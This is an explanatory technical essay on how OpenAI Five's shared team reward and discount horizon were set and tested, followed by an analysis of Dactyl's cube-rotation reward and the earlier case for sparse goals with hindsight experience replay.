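The team also conjectured that 1.0 would be best later in training, because it optimizes the reward that OpenAI cared about. This experiment did not test that, because it stopped far below the TrueSkill of 254 reached by the agent that beat OG, and even below the 210 at which Rerun first raised τ. Each run also kept one value of τ throughout, so none tested a schedule. A direct test would continue training copies of a strong agent trained at 0.8, some at 0.8 and others at 1.0. OpenAI ran an experiment of this kind for the discount horizon but reports none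 for team spirit.

OpenAI could not repeat every run, and four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, so small differences between neighboring values of τ may be due to chance. The small batches also make the gradient noisier, which probably makes high values of τ look worse than they would at full scale.

If the results carry over, Rerun's schedule raised team spirit too slowly. It stayed at 0.3 up to a rating of 210, although 0.5 was already faster at 150. Berner and colleagues call the schedule far from optimized.

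### Random team spirit

Soon after introducing team spirit, OpenAI tried choosing τ at random for each game from four fixed values. The network received the chosen value as an input, with each value encoded as 128 learned numbers. The team hoped that the agent would explore different styles of play, from very selfless to very selfish. OpenAI had reason to expect this to help because randomizing the heroes' health and speed had earlier made its one-against-one agent much harder for people to beat.

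After a short period of training, the team decided that the randomization wasn't helping and turned it off. Berner and colleagues give no figures, so the attempt is weak evidence against the idea. The trial may also have been too short for the network to learn four different goals at once. The team could not easily remove the extra input from a network that was already training, so it fixed the input at one of the four entries. Setting those 128 numbers to zero later raised the win rate, and nobody could explain why.

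### Divine Rapier

The Divine Rapier is a powerful item that a hero drops when it dies, and any hero, friend or enemy, can then pick it up. The original OpenAI Five had trained with the item since November 2018 without trouble. Rerun had every item available from the beginning, and its reward per game and TrueSkill rating both fell once its heroes started using the Rapier. When the team repeated the experiment with the Rapier banned, the rating kept improving.

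Berner and colleagues suspect that team spirit explains the difference between the two runs. In the original run, τ had already reached 1 when the Rapier was added, whereas Rerun started with τ at 0.3. Because the Rapier is so valuable and can change hands, it can make rewards swing widely, and they conjecture that these swings kept the original agent from learning a reliable value function.

Under the formula, sharing would dampen the swings in reward. Suppose the Rapier lets its holder earn an extra 5 points. If the holder dies and an enemy takes the item, the enemy earns the extra 5 instead, and subtracting the enemy team's average reward lowers every hero's reward on the first team by 1 point. At τ = 0 the original holder goes from +5 to −1, a swing of 6. The swing is 4.8 at τ = 0.3 and 2 at τ = 1. Raising τ from 0 to 1 increases each teammate's swing from 1 to 2, but the sum of the five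 squared swings falls from 40 to 20. If a teammate picks up the Rapier instead, nobody's reward changes at τ = 1.

The conjecture is plausible, but the two runs also differ in when the agent first encountered the Rapier. The original agent had already trained for five months, whereas Rerun's agent was a beginner. Beginners die often, so they would drop the item more, and their value functions are normally poor whatever the value of τ. Training one agent at τ = 1 and another at τ = 0.3, both with the Rapier from the start, could distinguish the two explanations. OpenAI did not report such a test.

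### Later tests of shared reward

*Megaverse* (2021), which introduced a fast simulator for training agents in three-dimensional worlds, directly tested team spirit under that name. It trained teams of two and four agents with PPO on eight tasks, either with individual rewards or with τ rising from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. Sharing rewards made no difference or worsened the results on seven of the tasks. In two of these, collecting objects and exploring a maze, agents can score well while ignoring each other, so sharing only added noise.

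The exception was a task in which agents stack boxes into a tower. Placing a box one level higher earns twice the reward, so with individual rewards the agents competed for the best placements, and four agents consistently did worse than one. Team spirit improved the results for both team sizes. Dota has similar conflicts over last hits and gold, which may be why sharing was useful there. The test used three random seeds and far less training than OpenAI Five had, so it doesn't show whether a τ of 1 helps in the long run on harder tasks.

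Researchers who train teams of language models now face the same choice. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers teams of agents more generally, argues that when agents are trained with PPO, a team score doesn't identify which of each agent's own actions to reinforce. Its method learns a team score by comparing how episodes ended, along with a weight for each agent's part in that score. The learned weights replace a hand-set τ, but they are the same in every situation.

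*COSAC* (2026) tested several rewards on teams of language models that answer multiple-choice reasoning questions. One reward was the share of agents that answered correctly, which is what τ = 1 gives if each agent earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Another was the share of agents that gave the most common answer if that answer was correct, and zero otherwise. If two of five agents are right and the other three give the same wrong answer, the first reward is 0.4 and the second is 0. *COSAC*'s method, which estimates how much each agent contributed, did best with both rewards and with an equal mix of them. Its lead was largest with the second reward, which depends most on what the agents do together. The experiment covered only ten questions.

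In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents with no individual credit. All the agents ran the same network, as OpenAI Five's heroes did, and the training algorithm gave all the text they wrote the same credit, based on the team's result. The team's average score on 16 benchmarks kept out of training rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier work in which PPO agents trained on the team's reward alone matched methods designed to divide credit.

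This amounts to training at τ = 1 from the first step. It probably works better for language models than it would have for OpenAI Five, because a language model already has individual skills before the training begins. OpenAI Five even had to learn how to walk to a lane, and its experiment suggests that individual rewards help most at that stage.

*s³* (2026) also rewards only the team, but it does not average individual rewards. Its agents share a reward if at least one of them finds the correct answer, minus up to a quarter for the amount of text they generate. The paper argues that an average would reward each agent for its own correct answer, which would encourage the agents to solve the problem separately and then argue toward a consensus. The objection partly applies to OpenAI Five at τ = 1, where the solo part of the reward is still an average of individual gold, health and kills.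 A hero that helps its team without changing any of these gets no reward for it until a tower falls or the game ends.

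## The discount horizon, and training on wins alone

The event weights and team spirit set how much reward a hero receives. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts while it is still minutes away, and OpenAI raised it during training. Raw values of γ are hard to compare. A γ of 0.9997 looks almost the same as 0.998, but it makes the agent look ahead nearly seven times as far. Berner and colleagues therefore convert γ into a stretch of game time called the horizon:

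H = T/(1 − γ).

Here T is the game time between two decisions, which is four frames at 30 frames a second, or 0.133 seconds. The formula comes from adding up a steady reward. An agent that earns 1 on every decision forever has a discounted return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the same return as earning 1 on each of 1/(1 − γ) decisions without discounting. Multiplying by T converts that number of decisions into seconds. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but progressively less. A reward one horizon away counts for 37% of its full value, and a reward three horizons away for 5%.

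OpenAI's 2018 announcement gave half-lives instead. The half-life is the delay at which a reward counts half as much as an immediate one. Solving γⁿ = ½ for n gives about 0.69/(1 − γ) decisions when γ is close to 1, so the half-life is about 0.69 times the horizon. The table lists all the settings on one scale.

| γ | Horizon (seconds) | Half-life (seconds) | Weight of a reward five minutes away | Where OpenAI used it |
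|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9970 | 45 | 31 | 0.1% | Resumed-training experiment |
| 0.9978 | 60 | 42 | 0.7% | Start of the run that beat OG |
| 0.998 | 67 | 46 | 1% | Start of the run announced in June 2018 |
| 0.9985 | 90 | 62 | 4% | Resumed-training experiment |
| 0.9993 | 180 | 125 | 19% | Start of Rerun; resumed-training experiment |
| 0.9996 | 360 | 250 | 43% | End of Rerun; resumed-training experiment |
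| 0.9997 | 444 | 308 | 51% | End of the run announced in June 2018 |
| 0.9998 | 720 | 499 | 66% | Resumed-training experiment |
| 0.99984 | 840 | 582 | 70% | End of the run that beat OG |
| 0.99996 | 3,600 | 2,495 | 92% | Five-hero run rewarded only for winning |

Because 1 − γ is so small, rounding γ can change the horizon a lot. A γ of exactly 0.9993 gives 190 seconds, not 180, and 0.9997 could stand for anything from about 380 to 530 seconds. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) avoids the problem for the final agent by writing its γ as 1 − 1/6300, a horizon of exactly 840 seconds. For a separate set of predictions, the paper uses 1 − 1/900, a horizon of 120 seconds, but gives this γ as 0.998, which would mean 67 seconds.

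These horizons were long by the standards of 2018. OpenAI noted that the longest half-life was 0.5 seconds in the original PPO paper, 4.4 seconds in *Rainbow*, and 46 seconds in *Observe and Look Further*. Many researchers, including OpenAI's own, had expected long horizons to require new methods such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits a long task into subtasks. OpenAI kept PPO and made the training run much larger.

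### What a short horizon leaves out

A hero at minute 35 can either collect some gold now or help with something that brings a reward later. The next table shows how much gold would bring the same discounted reward as helping. It uses the 2019 event weights, sets team spirit to 0, and includes the weighting for game time.

| Horizon | A tier 1 tower that falls in three minutes | A win in ten minutes |
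|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 16 gold | 0.2 gold |
| 180 seconds | 118 gold | 180 gold |
| 360 seconds | 195 gold | 940 gold |
| 840 seconds | 260 gold | 2,400 gold |

With a horizon of 60 seconds, a win ten minutes away is worth almost nothing to the agent. It learns to collect whatever rewards the event table gives in the next minute or two, and the reward for winning affects its play only in the last few minutes of a game. Lengthening the horizon to 840 seconds makes the tower about 16 times as valuable relative to gold, and the win about 10,000 times. OpenAI also made minor changes to the event weights during training, so the longer horizon was not the only influence on how the agent traded gold against winning.

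The weighting for game time acts as an extra discount on every reward except the win. By itself, it is like a horizon of about 1,175 seconds. Combined with the discount horizon of 840 seconds, it gives the rewards for gold and towers an effective horizon of about 490 seconds, while the reward for winning keeps the full 840 seconds.

OpenAI Five's style of play changed during training in a way that fits the longer horizon. Berner and colleagues write that early on it favored large group fights over accumulating resources for later. It either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost slowly, often after more than 45. Later it gave more resources to its strongest heroes and avoided fights when it was behind. OpenAI changed many other things in the same months, so the horizon may not be the cause.

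OpenAI saw similar signs in June 2018. The professional commentator Blitz judged the agent's last-hitting about average for Dota players, but its choice of objectives matched a common professional strategy. Heroes that group up to attack towers give up gold they could have collected in the meantime, and OpenAI took this sacrifice as evidence that the agent was optimizing over a long horizon. The reward table could produce some of the same behavior, because it gives each of the five heroes a reward when their team destroys a tower.

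### Why training starts with a short one

A short horizon makes it easier to detect the immediate effect of an action. If the reward on each decision varies independently and by the same amount, the variance of the return is proportional to 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which is nearly proportional to the horizon when γ is close to 1. Going from 60 to 840 seconds therefore makes the variance about 14 times as large, and the agent needs about 14 times as much data to detect the same immediate effect.

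Discounting also shrinks effects that arrive late. If an action pays off after d seconds, its effect on the return shrinks by a factor of e^(−d/H). The data needed to detect an effect grows with the variance and falls with the square of the effect, so it is proportional to

H × e^(2d/H).

This is smallest when H = 2d. The table compares four of OpenAI's horizons for three delays, with the best of the four set to 1.

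| Delay before the action pays off | H = 60 s | H = 180 s | H = 360 s | H = 840 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 1.3 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 minutes | 770 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1 |

A beginner has to learn skills that pay off within seconds, such as landing a last hit or running away from a tower. A 60-second horizon suits these skills. It would make a five-minute plan almost impossible to learn, but a beginner can't carry out such a plan anyway, and neither can its teammates or opponents. Once the basic skills are in place, most of what remains to learn takes longer to pay off.

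The model leaves out the value function, even though the value function removes part of the noise. OpenAI's version of PPO used generalized advantage estimation. For each decision, the training code takes the reward plus the discounted value estimate afterwards and subtracts the value estimate before. It then adds the same quantity for each later decision, multiplying the weight by 0.95γ at each step. The weight is about 36% after 20 steps (2.7 seconds) and practically zero by the end of the 34-second slices of play on which OpenAI trained.

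A tower that falls five minutes later can therefore affect an earlier decision only through the value function. The network has to learn that a certain position tends to lead to a fallen tower, and the decision that led to that position then gets credit within seconds. This is how OpenAI Five could train with a 14-minute horizon on 34-second slices of games. Raiman and colleagues point out that the training code traced errors back through the network's memory for an even shorter time, only 16 decisions or about 2.1 seconds. A longer horizon makes the value function harder to learn, because it has to predict rewards further ahead, and its predictions are poor early in training.

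### The schedules and the resumed-training experiment

In the run that beat OG, OpenAI raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds. The team lacked the computing power to test each setting in a separate run, so it worked by trial and error in the main run, changing settings when improvement leveled off and later reverting some of the changes.

Rerun had a simpler schedule. Its horizon stayed at 180 seconds for the first 20 days. OpenAI then raised it to 360 seconds over a day or two, starting when Rerun's TrueSkill rating was 232. OpenAI planned a further increase to 840 seconds but ended the run before making it because Rerun had already surpassed the original agent.

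Berner and colleagues list the increase in horizon from 360 to 840 seconds among changes that "were ultimately not important". Elsewhere they expect that Rerun would have kept improving, partly because its horizon had not reached the final setting. Both can be true if 840 seconds helps only above the level of the agent that beat OG. Rerun supports the narrower claim that 360 seconds was enough to reach that level. It also had the final version of the game and the larger network from its first day, so it doesn't show how the original agent would have done without the increase.

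OpenAI tested the horizon directly by taking a skilled agent trained at 180 seconds and continuing to train copies of it at 45, 90, 180, 360 and 720 seconds. It measured each copy's win rate against the original agent. Win rate is a good measure because changing γ changes the return itself, so returns at different horizons can't be compared. The win rate rose with the horizon, with smaller gains at longer horizons.

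The experiment covered about 2,000 versions of the network, which would have taken Rerun less than two days, so it can't show whether the gains last. It also started from a single agent, and Berner and colleagues report no repeats. They chose a skilled agent because they did not expect a beginner to plan far ahead, and they did not run the same comparison from scratch. The case for starting with a short horizon therefore rests on the argument about noise and the fact that both long runs started that way.

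Berner and colleagues conclude that the training could accurately assign credit for rewards 6 to 12 minutes in the future. The win rates are consistent with that conclusion, but there is another possible explanation. A longer horizon also gives winning more weight relative to gold, as in the table above, so an agent with imperfect credit assignment might improve simply because its objective is closer to winning. Repeating the experiment with a 180-second horizon and a larger reward for winning would help separate the two effects.

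### Evidence of plans

Raiman and colleagues looked for signs of long-term plans in the agent's network. They trained small additional networks to read the agent's memory and predict future events, such as which enemy buildings a hero would help destroy. The agent received no reward for making its memory readable.

In 1,000 self-play games, predictions of a team's own attacks on buildings reached their best accuracy after about 10,000 versions of the network. Predictions of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the end of training, at 56,000 versions, and agents with more training predicted attacks further in advance. The paper reports evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the network predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, it predicted an attack on a tower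 in the enemy base until an enemy hero arrived to defend it.

Ninety seconds is far less than the final horizon of 840 seconds, but the method could not have found much longer plans. Its predictions used the 120-second horizon mentioned earlier, so an event five minutes away had a target value of at most 0.08, close to the target for an event that never happens. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the agent had a plan. Five heroes walking toward a tower will probably attack it, so the memory may record only where they are, not what they intend.

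The agent may not need an explicit plan to benefit from a long horizon. If the value function has learned that controlling part of the map tends to lead to reward ten minutes later, the policy can learn to take control of it without representing the later steps.

### How rewards and horizon substitute for each other

Each reward for an intermediate event is a proxy for a later result. Destroying a tower matters because it makes a win more likely, and the agent gets the reward immediately, perhaps half an hour before the win. An agent with a short horizon can then act well without looking ahead to the end of the game. The designers have in effect specified part of what the value function would otherwise have to learn.

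With a perfect reward table, the horizon could shrink to a single decision. Potential-based shaping achieves this when the potential is the value function of the best policy, because the next reward is then enough to identify the best action. Without shaping, the horizon has to cover the whole game, or early decisions get almost no credit. At the start of a 45-minute game, a win at the end counts for about three ten-millionths of its full value with a 180-second horizon, compared with 47% with a one-hour horizon.

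OpenAI Five was between these extremes. People who knew the game wrote its reward table as a rough guide to winning, and a longer horizon let the agent learn where the table was wrong. For example, a hero may have to give up gold now for a fight that decides the game ten minutes later, and the table can't cover every such case. A strong agent has more to gain from these exceptions, which is a reason to lengthen the horizon as the agent improves.

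A designer can therefore spend less effort on the reward table by using a longer horizon, but the learning signal becomes noisier. Suppose one choice raises the chance of winning from 50% to 50.1%. With wins as the only signal, an agent would need about two million games with each choice to detect the difference at two standard errors. A last hit, by contrast, gives a reward of about 0.4 within a second or two. The value function greatly reduces the number of games needed by generalizing from similar positions, but it has to learn from the same wins and losses.

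### One hero, rewarded only for winning

OpenAI had tried removing the shaped rewards before it trained a full team. Its earlier bot played one-on-one Dota 2 and beat several top professionals in August 2017. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), the bot was rewarded for winning and for basic measures such as health and last hits. OpenAI then trained a version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost.

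OpenAI reported in 2018 that the win-only version learned about ten times more slowly and that its progress stalled somewhat in the middle, whereas the team's learning curves were usually smooth. It reached a TrueSkill of 70, about semi-professional level, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one bot. The run used 4,500 processor cores and 16 K80 graphics chips, far fewer than the 128,000 cores and 256 graphics chips OpenAI Five was training on at the time.

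The bots rated 70 and 90 differed in more than their reward. OpenAI attributed its best bot's progress to improvements in every part of the system. The team had separately trained the opening, in which a hero blocks its own creeps to slow them down, and an update to that part added a point of TrueSkill. It also expanded the list of items the bot could buy after a professional beat it with an unusual choice. The 20-point gap may therefore overstate the shaped reward's contribution. The slower learning is better evidence, although OpenAI gave only a rough estimate of how much slower it was.

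One-against-one games are also much easier to learn from wins alone. They are far shorter than full games. On an empty lane, OpenAI's best bot destroyed the enemy tower in under ten minutes. At the later agent's rate of 7.5 decisions a second, ten minutes is 4,500 decisions, all by one hero. In a full game, five heroes make about 100,000 decisions that lead to a single win or loss. The 2018 result showed that a win-only reward can work, but it gave little evidence about whether it would work at that scale.

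### Five heroes, rewarded only for winning

Berner and colleagues later tested training on wins alone in the full game. They set all the rewards for intermediate events to zero, kept the reward for winning, and lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to one hour. The other settings matched a baseline run with the shaped reward. They call the test small-scale and do not describe its hardware. Their other small experiments used 64 GPUs to update the network, another 64 to run it, and 6,400 CPU cores to play the games, and the win-only run may have used the same.

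The win-only run reached a TrueSkill of 155 and consistently beat the hand-scripted player, which was rated 100. The team called the result surprising. The 55-point gap is more than six times the difference that gives the stronger side an 80% win rate. The agent was still about 100 points below the version that beat OG, but that version had far more training, so the baseline trained with the shaped reward is the fairer comparison. The win-only agent needed much more play than that baseline to reach the same rating. Small runs with the shaped reward passed 175 in about a week.

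The team watched the games and found that the agent rewarded only for winning played the beginning badly but had learned to coordinate fights near the end. Credit for a win spreads backward from the end of the game, so the value function has to learn which late positions win before it can learn which early ones lead to them. An agent that has not yet learned the early game can still practice the late game, because every training game reaches an end.

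The experiment changed the reward and the horizon together, so it can't show how much of the slowdown came from each. It didn't test a shaped reward with a one-hour horizon or a win-only reward with a 180-second horizon. The win-only agent would almost certainly have done badly with the shorter horizon, since nearly all of the game would have had no signal, which explains why the team lengthened it. Testing the shaped reward with a one-hour horizon would be more informative, because if that agent also learned slowly, the horizon would be responsible for part of the slowdown. This seems likely given the argument about noise, since the one-hour horizon is 20 times as long.

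Both win-only runs learned to play reasonably well, so shaping was not necessary for learning to start. Berner and colleagues write elsewhere in their paper that the added rewards were important for successful training. The training of OpenAI Five supports this if success means beating the world champions, OG, with the computing power available. Updating the network alone took about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. If the tenfold slowdown from the one-against-one game held in the full game, a win-only agent would have needed about 7,700. The slowdown would probably be larger, because the full game is longer and has five times as many heroes.

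Nobody knows how good the win-only agent would have become with that much training. Its one advantage over the shaped agent was an objective very close to the real goal, since it earned nothing for collecting gold in a game it went on to lose. A shaped agent with a long horizon may learn faster but end up with a slightly worse policy, and comparing it with a fully trained win-only agent would show how much worse. The win-only run stopped too early for that comparison, and Berner and colleagues call the tradeoff an interesting direction for future work.

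### Other ways to learn from a distant result

Other systems have reduced the need for shaping by starting with more skill or by improving the value function. AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II at about the same time, is a close comparison because its games also last thousands of decisions. Raiman and colleagues note that it, too, reached a superhuman level without hierarchical methods. According to Berner and colleagues, AlphaStar used statistics from human replays to guide choices such as the order of construction, which OpenAI had left to scripts.

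During training, AlphaStar's value function also received information about the whole game, including what was hidden from the policy. With full information, a value function can estimate the chance of winning more accurately, so more of the credit for a distant win reaches the decisions that caused it. The system doesn't need the value function when it plays, because only the policy makes decisions then. Berner and colleagues thought the same method was promising for Dota 2. It would probably help most with a long horizon or a win-only reward, where the value function has the most to predict.

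The language models that Zarov and colleagues trained on team results alone in 2026 also started with prior skill. Such a start would probably have saved the win-only Dota agent the most training in the early game, where the agent was weakest.

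## Dactyl's reward for turning a cube

OpenAI Five's reward had to guide play whose result came 45 minutes later. A skilled robot hand can turn a block to a target orientation in seconds, so Dactyl's reward could be much shorter. Andrychowicz and colleagues define the reward at each decision as

r_t = d_t − d_(t+1),

where d_t is the angle between the block's orientation and the target before the action, and d_(t+1) is the angle after it. The hand receives an extra 5 when the angle falls below 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees), which counts as reaching the target, and −20 when it drops the block.

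Any two orientations of a block differ by a single rotation about some axis. The angle d is the size of that rotation, so it is at most π radians (180 degrees).

### What a target and a drop are worth

Over a series of decisions with the same target, the first term adds up to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_(T−1) − d_T) = d₀ − d_T.

The intermediate angles cancel, as in the proof of the shaping theorem, so only the net turn toward the target counts. If the hand rocks the block 0.3 radians toward the target and back, it gains 0.3 in reward and then loses it.

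The next table follows a hand that reaches one target and then drops the block. Each row covers several decisions.

| What happens | Angle before | Angle after | First term | Bonus or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fingers turn the block toward the target | 2.2 | 1.5 | +0.7 | |
| The block slips back | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.3 | |
| The block reaches the target | 1.8 | 0.4 | +1.4 | +5 |
| A new target appears, and the fingers turn the block toward it | 2.4 | 1.9 | +0.5 | |
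| The hand drops the block | | | | −20 |

Reaching the first target earns a reward of 1.8 + 5 = 6.8, and the slip along the way does not change this total. The total reward for the episode is −12.7.

A starting angle of 2.2 radians is typical. The average angle between two random orientations is π/2 + 2/π, or 2.21 radians. OpenAI's targets were slightly less random, because one face of the block always pointed straight up. If the block also starts with a face up, the target has the same face on top one time in six, at an average angle of 1.57 radians; the opposite face one time in six, always at π; and a side face four times in six, at an average of 2.18. The overall average is 2.24 radians.

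A drop therefore cancels the reward from about three targets (20/6.8 = 2.9). If a hand reaches each target with probability p and otherwise drops the block, trying is better than holding the block still, which earns nothing, only if 6.8p is greater than 20(1 − p), so p has to be above about 75%. In ten trials on the physical robot, the trained hand reached 188 targets and failed nine times, a success rate of about 95%. A hand early in training is likely to be far below 75%, so the penalty could in principle teach it to do nothing. Andrychowicz and colleagues do not report this problem or any tests of other values for the reward of 5 and the penalty of 20.

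Dropping the cube brings a penalty and also ends the episode, so a skilled hand loses the rewards for all the targets it would have reached afterwards. Training allowed up to 8 seconds for each target. Even at that slowest pace, the discounted value of continuing is about 31, which is more than the penalty.

### The discount factor and the shaping theorem

Appendix D.1 of the paper lists a single discount factor γ of 0.998, and Andrychowicz and colleagues describe no schedule for raising it, whereas OpenAI Five's γ rose during training. The hand made a decision every 0.08 seconds, so its horizon was 0.08/0.002 = 40 seconds and its half-life was about 28 seconds. Forty seconds covers at least five targets if the hand reaches each one within the 8-second limit, so there was less reason to lengthen the horizon than in Dota.

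The first term of the reward is close to potential-based shaping. Let the potential be minus the angle, Φ = −d, so that it rises as the block approaches the target. The theorem then calls for a reward of d_t − γd_(t+1). Dactyl's term differs from it by a small amount:

d_t − d_(t+1) = [d_t − γd_(t+1)] − (1 − γ)d_(t+1).

The leftover part is a penalty of 0.002 times the remaining angle on every decision. If the block stayed 2.2 radians from the target for all 100 decisions that training allowed, the penalty would be 0.0044 per decision and 0.44 in total, compared with a reward of 5 for reaching the target. The penalty also encourages the hand to bring the block close to the target sooner.

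With discounting, rocking the block earns more than zero, but still less than turning it toward the target once and leaving it there. A hand that turns the block 0.1 radians toward the target and back forever collects a discounted total of 0.1/(1 + γ), or about 0.05, compared with 0.1 for a single turn.

The reward departs further from the theorem when a new target appears, because the angle jumps from about 0.4 to about 2.2 and strict shaping would subtract 1.8 from the reward. The figure of 6.8 for each target assumes that the code made no such deduction, which is the natural reading of the paper's definition. On that reading, the first term adds about 1.8 per target to the bonus of 5. The hand can't collect this repeatedly without reaching targets, since the most it can earn from progress without reaching the current target is π − 0.4, or 2.7. In Dota, by contrast, a team can keep collecting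 gold throughout a game it goes on to lose.

The first term, the change in angle, gave some feedback on nearly every decision. This was useful because Dactyl's training code ran PPO on slices of ten decisions, or 0.8 seconds, and most slices would contain neither a success nor a drop. With only the 5 for a success and the −20 for a drop, the policy would have learned from those slices mainly through the value function. During training, the value function also received information that the policy lacked, such as the angles of the finger joints and the speed of the block.

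### What the reward leaves out

The reward has no term for how the fingers should hold the block, which fingers should move, or how smoothly they should move. The block's position in the hand affects the reward only through the penalty for dropping it. Andrychowicz and colleagues write that they used no human demonstrations and "do not encode any prior into the reward function."

The hand nevertheless learned several grasps that people use, including a pinch between two fingertips and a tripod grip with three fingers. It also learned to pivot the block between two fingers, to reposition some fingers while the others held the block, and to use gravity to help turn it. For precision grips, it usually paired the thumb with the little finger, whereas people use the index or middle finger. The Shadow hand's little finger has an extra joint, which may explain the difference. A reward for human-looking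 grasps would have discouraged this grip.

The claim that the reward contains no prior is true for grasps and finger movements, but the first term favors turning the block directly toward the target. If the hand has to turn the block the wrong way to get a better grip, it loses reward at once and regains it later. The total is nearly unaffected, but the policy has to learn that the earlier loss leads to the later gain.

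Abrupt movements could damage the robot, so the engineers passed the policy's commands through a filter that averaged each command with earlier ones. They used the same filter in simulation and on the robot, and the hand moved more smoothly without a reward for smoothness.

The reward did not discourage the hand from tilting its wrist down. On the physical robot, the most common failure was dropping the block during this movement, and the wrist joint also broke more often than any other. The team locked the joint instead of adding a penalty for moving it. Training from scratch with a locked wrist had proved difficult, so the team continued training an existing policy. The median number of successes in a row on the robot rose from 13 to 28.5.

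### Results, and the work on the simulator

Andrychowicz and colleagues ran 100 trials for each task in simulation and ten on the robot. The best possible result was 50 successes.

| Task | Median in simulation | Median on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Block, located by motion tracking | 50 | 13 |
| Block, motion tracking, wrist locked | 50 | 28.5 |
| Block, located by cameras | 33 | 11.5 |
| Eight-sided prism, motion tracking | 30 | 5 |

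The robot's ten trials with a median of 13 successes ranged from 1 to 50, so small differences between medians mean little.

In simulation, the policy did nearly everything the reward was designed to encourage. Most of the remaining difficulty was getting it to work on a real hand. OpenAI's simulator treated the soft fingertips as rigid and left out the tendons that move the real fingers. To make up for such errors, the team used domain randomization, which trains the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. Each episode had new values for friction, mass, joint damping, gravity and other properties, along with added noise, delays and random pushes on the block.

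OpenAI used the same reward to train policies with different randomizations. Policies trained without any randomization had a median of 0 successes on the robot. The median was 2 when training left out only the random physical properties, and also 2 when it left out only the effects that the simulator did not model, such as delays and slack in the tendons.

Randomization, which made the policy robust to different physics, also accounted for about 97% of the simulated experience. In the plain simulator, the policy learned to turn the block with about 3 years of experience, which took 1.5 hours. With full randomization, it needed about 100 years of experience, or 50 hours, to reach the same performance.

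Those figures measure computer time, not people's effort. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, a later OpenAI paper by Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), attributes the 2018 results to "multiple months of iterative manual tuning" in a passage comparing hand-designed randomization with an automatic method. The 2018 team had also used a program to fit 264 simulator settings to recordings of the real fingers. The reward, by comparison, had three weights and a tolerance.

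The hand-tuned randomization worked poorly after the hardware changed. In 2019, Akkaya and colleagues reran the original policy on their modified robot, and its median fell from 13 to 2. A new policy trained with the old randomization had a median of 1. They then used automatic domain randomization, which starts with a single simulated environment and widens the range of each property whenever the policy does well enough. This method reached a median of 11.5 with the same training time and settings as the new policy, and 42 in a much longer and larger training run.

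The reward was the same throughout, so the improvement from 13 to 42 came from other changes. The best policy also had a larger network than in 2018 and far more training, so comparing 1 with 11.5 isolates the effect of the automatic method better than comparing 13 with 42.

### The earlier case for sparse goals

Most of Dactyl's designers had recently argued against shaped rewards. Seven of them co-wrote *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a ten-author paper on learning from success and failure alone. The paper argues that shaping requires expertise in both reinforcement learning and the task, and can't be used when nobody knows what good behavior looks like. It cites a brick-stacking robot whose reward had five complicated terms that all needed careful weighting.

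An alternative reward is 0 if the object is at its goal and −1 otherwise. This is hard to learn from because an untrained network almost never succeeds, so almost every decision gets the same −1. Hindsight experience replay addresses this by changing the goal after an attempt. If a robot arm tries to push a box to one spot and the box ends up at another, the algorithm stores the attempt a second time as though the second spot had been the goal. This copy contains a success, so the network learns from it how to move a box to that spot. Since the network receives the goal as an input, what it learns about one goal helps it with others.

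The paper illustrates the method with a task in which an agent flips bits in a row of 0s and 1s, one at a time, until the row matches a target. A standard algorithm solved this for rows of up to 13 bits. With hindsight replay, it solved rows of 50 bits, which have about a million billion possible states.

The team then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box and place it. With hindsight replay and the 0 or −1 reward, the arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly. The team also tried several shaped rewards based on the distance to the goal, including the distance before a move minus the distance after it. Dactyl later used the same form of reward, with angles in place of distances. The arm didn't learn any of the tasks with any of these shaped rewards, with or without hindsight replay.

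*Hindsight Experience Replay* gives two possible reasons. First, the shaped reward differs a lot from the test of success, which is whether the object is within a certain distance of the goal at the end. Second, the shaped reward penalizes moves in the wrong direction, which discourages exploration. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all, since a clumsy push could only lower their reward.

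Andrychowicz and Zaremba, two members of the group, also worked on *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng et al., 2017), which combined hindsight replay with randomized physics. The paper warns that a shaped reward may bias a policy toward worse behavior, and uses the 0 or −1 reward instead.

In February 2018, five months before announcing Dactyl, OpenAI applied the sparse reward to the same model of hand and a block. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) compared sparse and dense rewards, each with and without hindsight replay. The sparse reward worked significantly better than the dense one on the hand tasks with replay, but the algorithm often failed to learn without it.

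Plappert and colleagues explain that a value function is easier to learn for a sparse reward, because it only has to distinguish successful states from failed ones. For a dense reward, it has to estimate a complicated function of distances and angles. They also argue that a dense reward biases the policy toward one strategy. It might be better to grasp the object well before turning it, but a dense reward rewards turning it toward the goal right away.

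Andrychowicz and colleagues do not explain why Dactyl went back to a shaped reward. The most likely reason is that Dactyl was trained with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's own recent attempts. Hindsight replay needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from attempts made by a different policy or for a different goal. Plappert and colleagues listed combining hindsight replay with PPO as an open research problem, and OpenAI already had a version of PPO that ran on thousands of processors.

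The difference in scale may also explain why shaping worked for Dactyl. Plappert and colleagues trained on 38 million decisions for the harder tasks, or about 18 days of experience. Dactyl used about 60 times as much experience without randomization and about 2,000 times as much with it, which gave a clumsy policy far more chances to discover useful movements. Dactyl's bonus and penalty also tied the total reward more closely to success than a reward based on distance alone would have, which addresses the first of the two objections from 2017.

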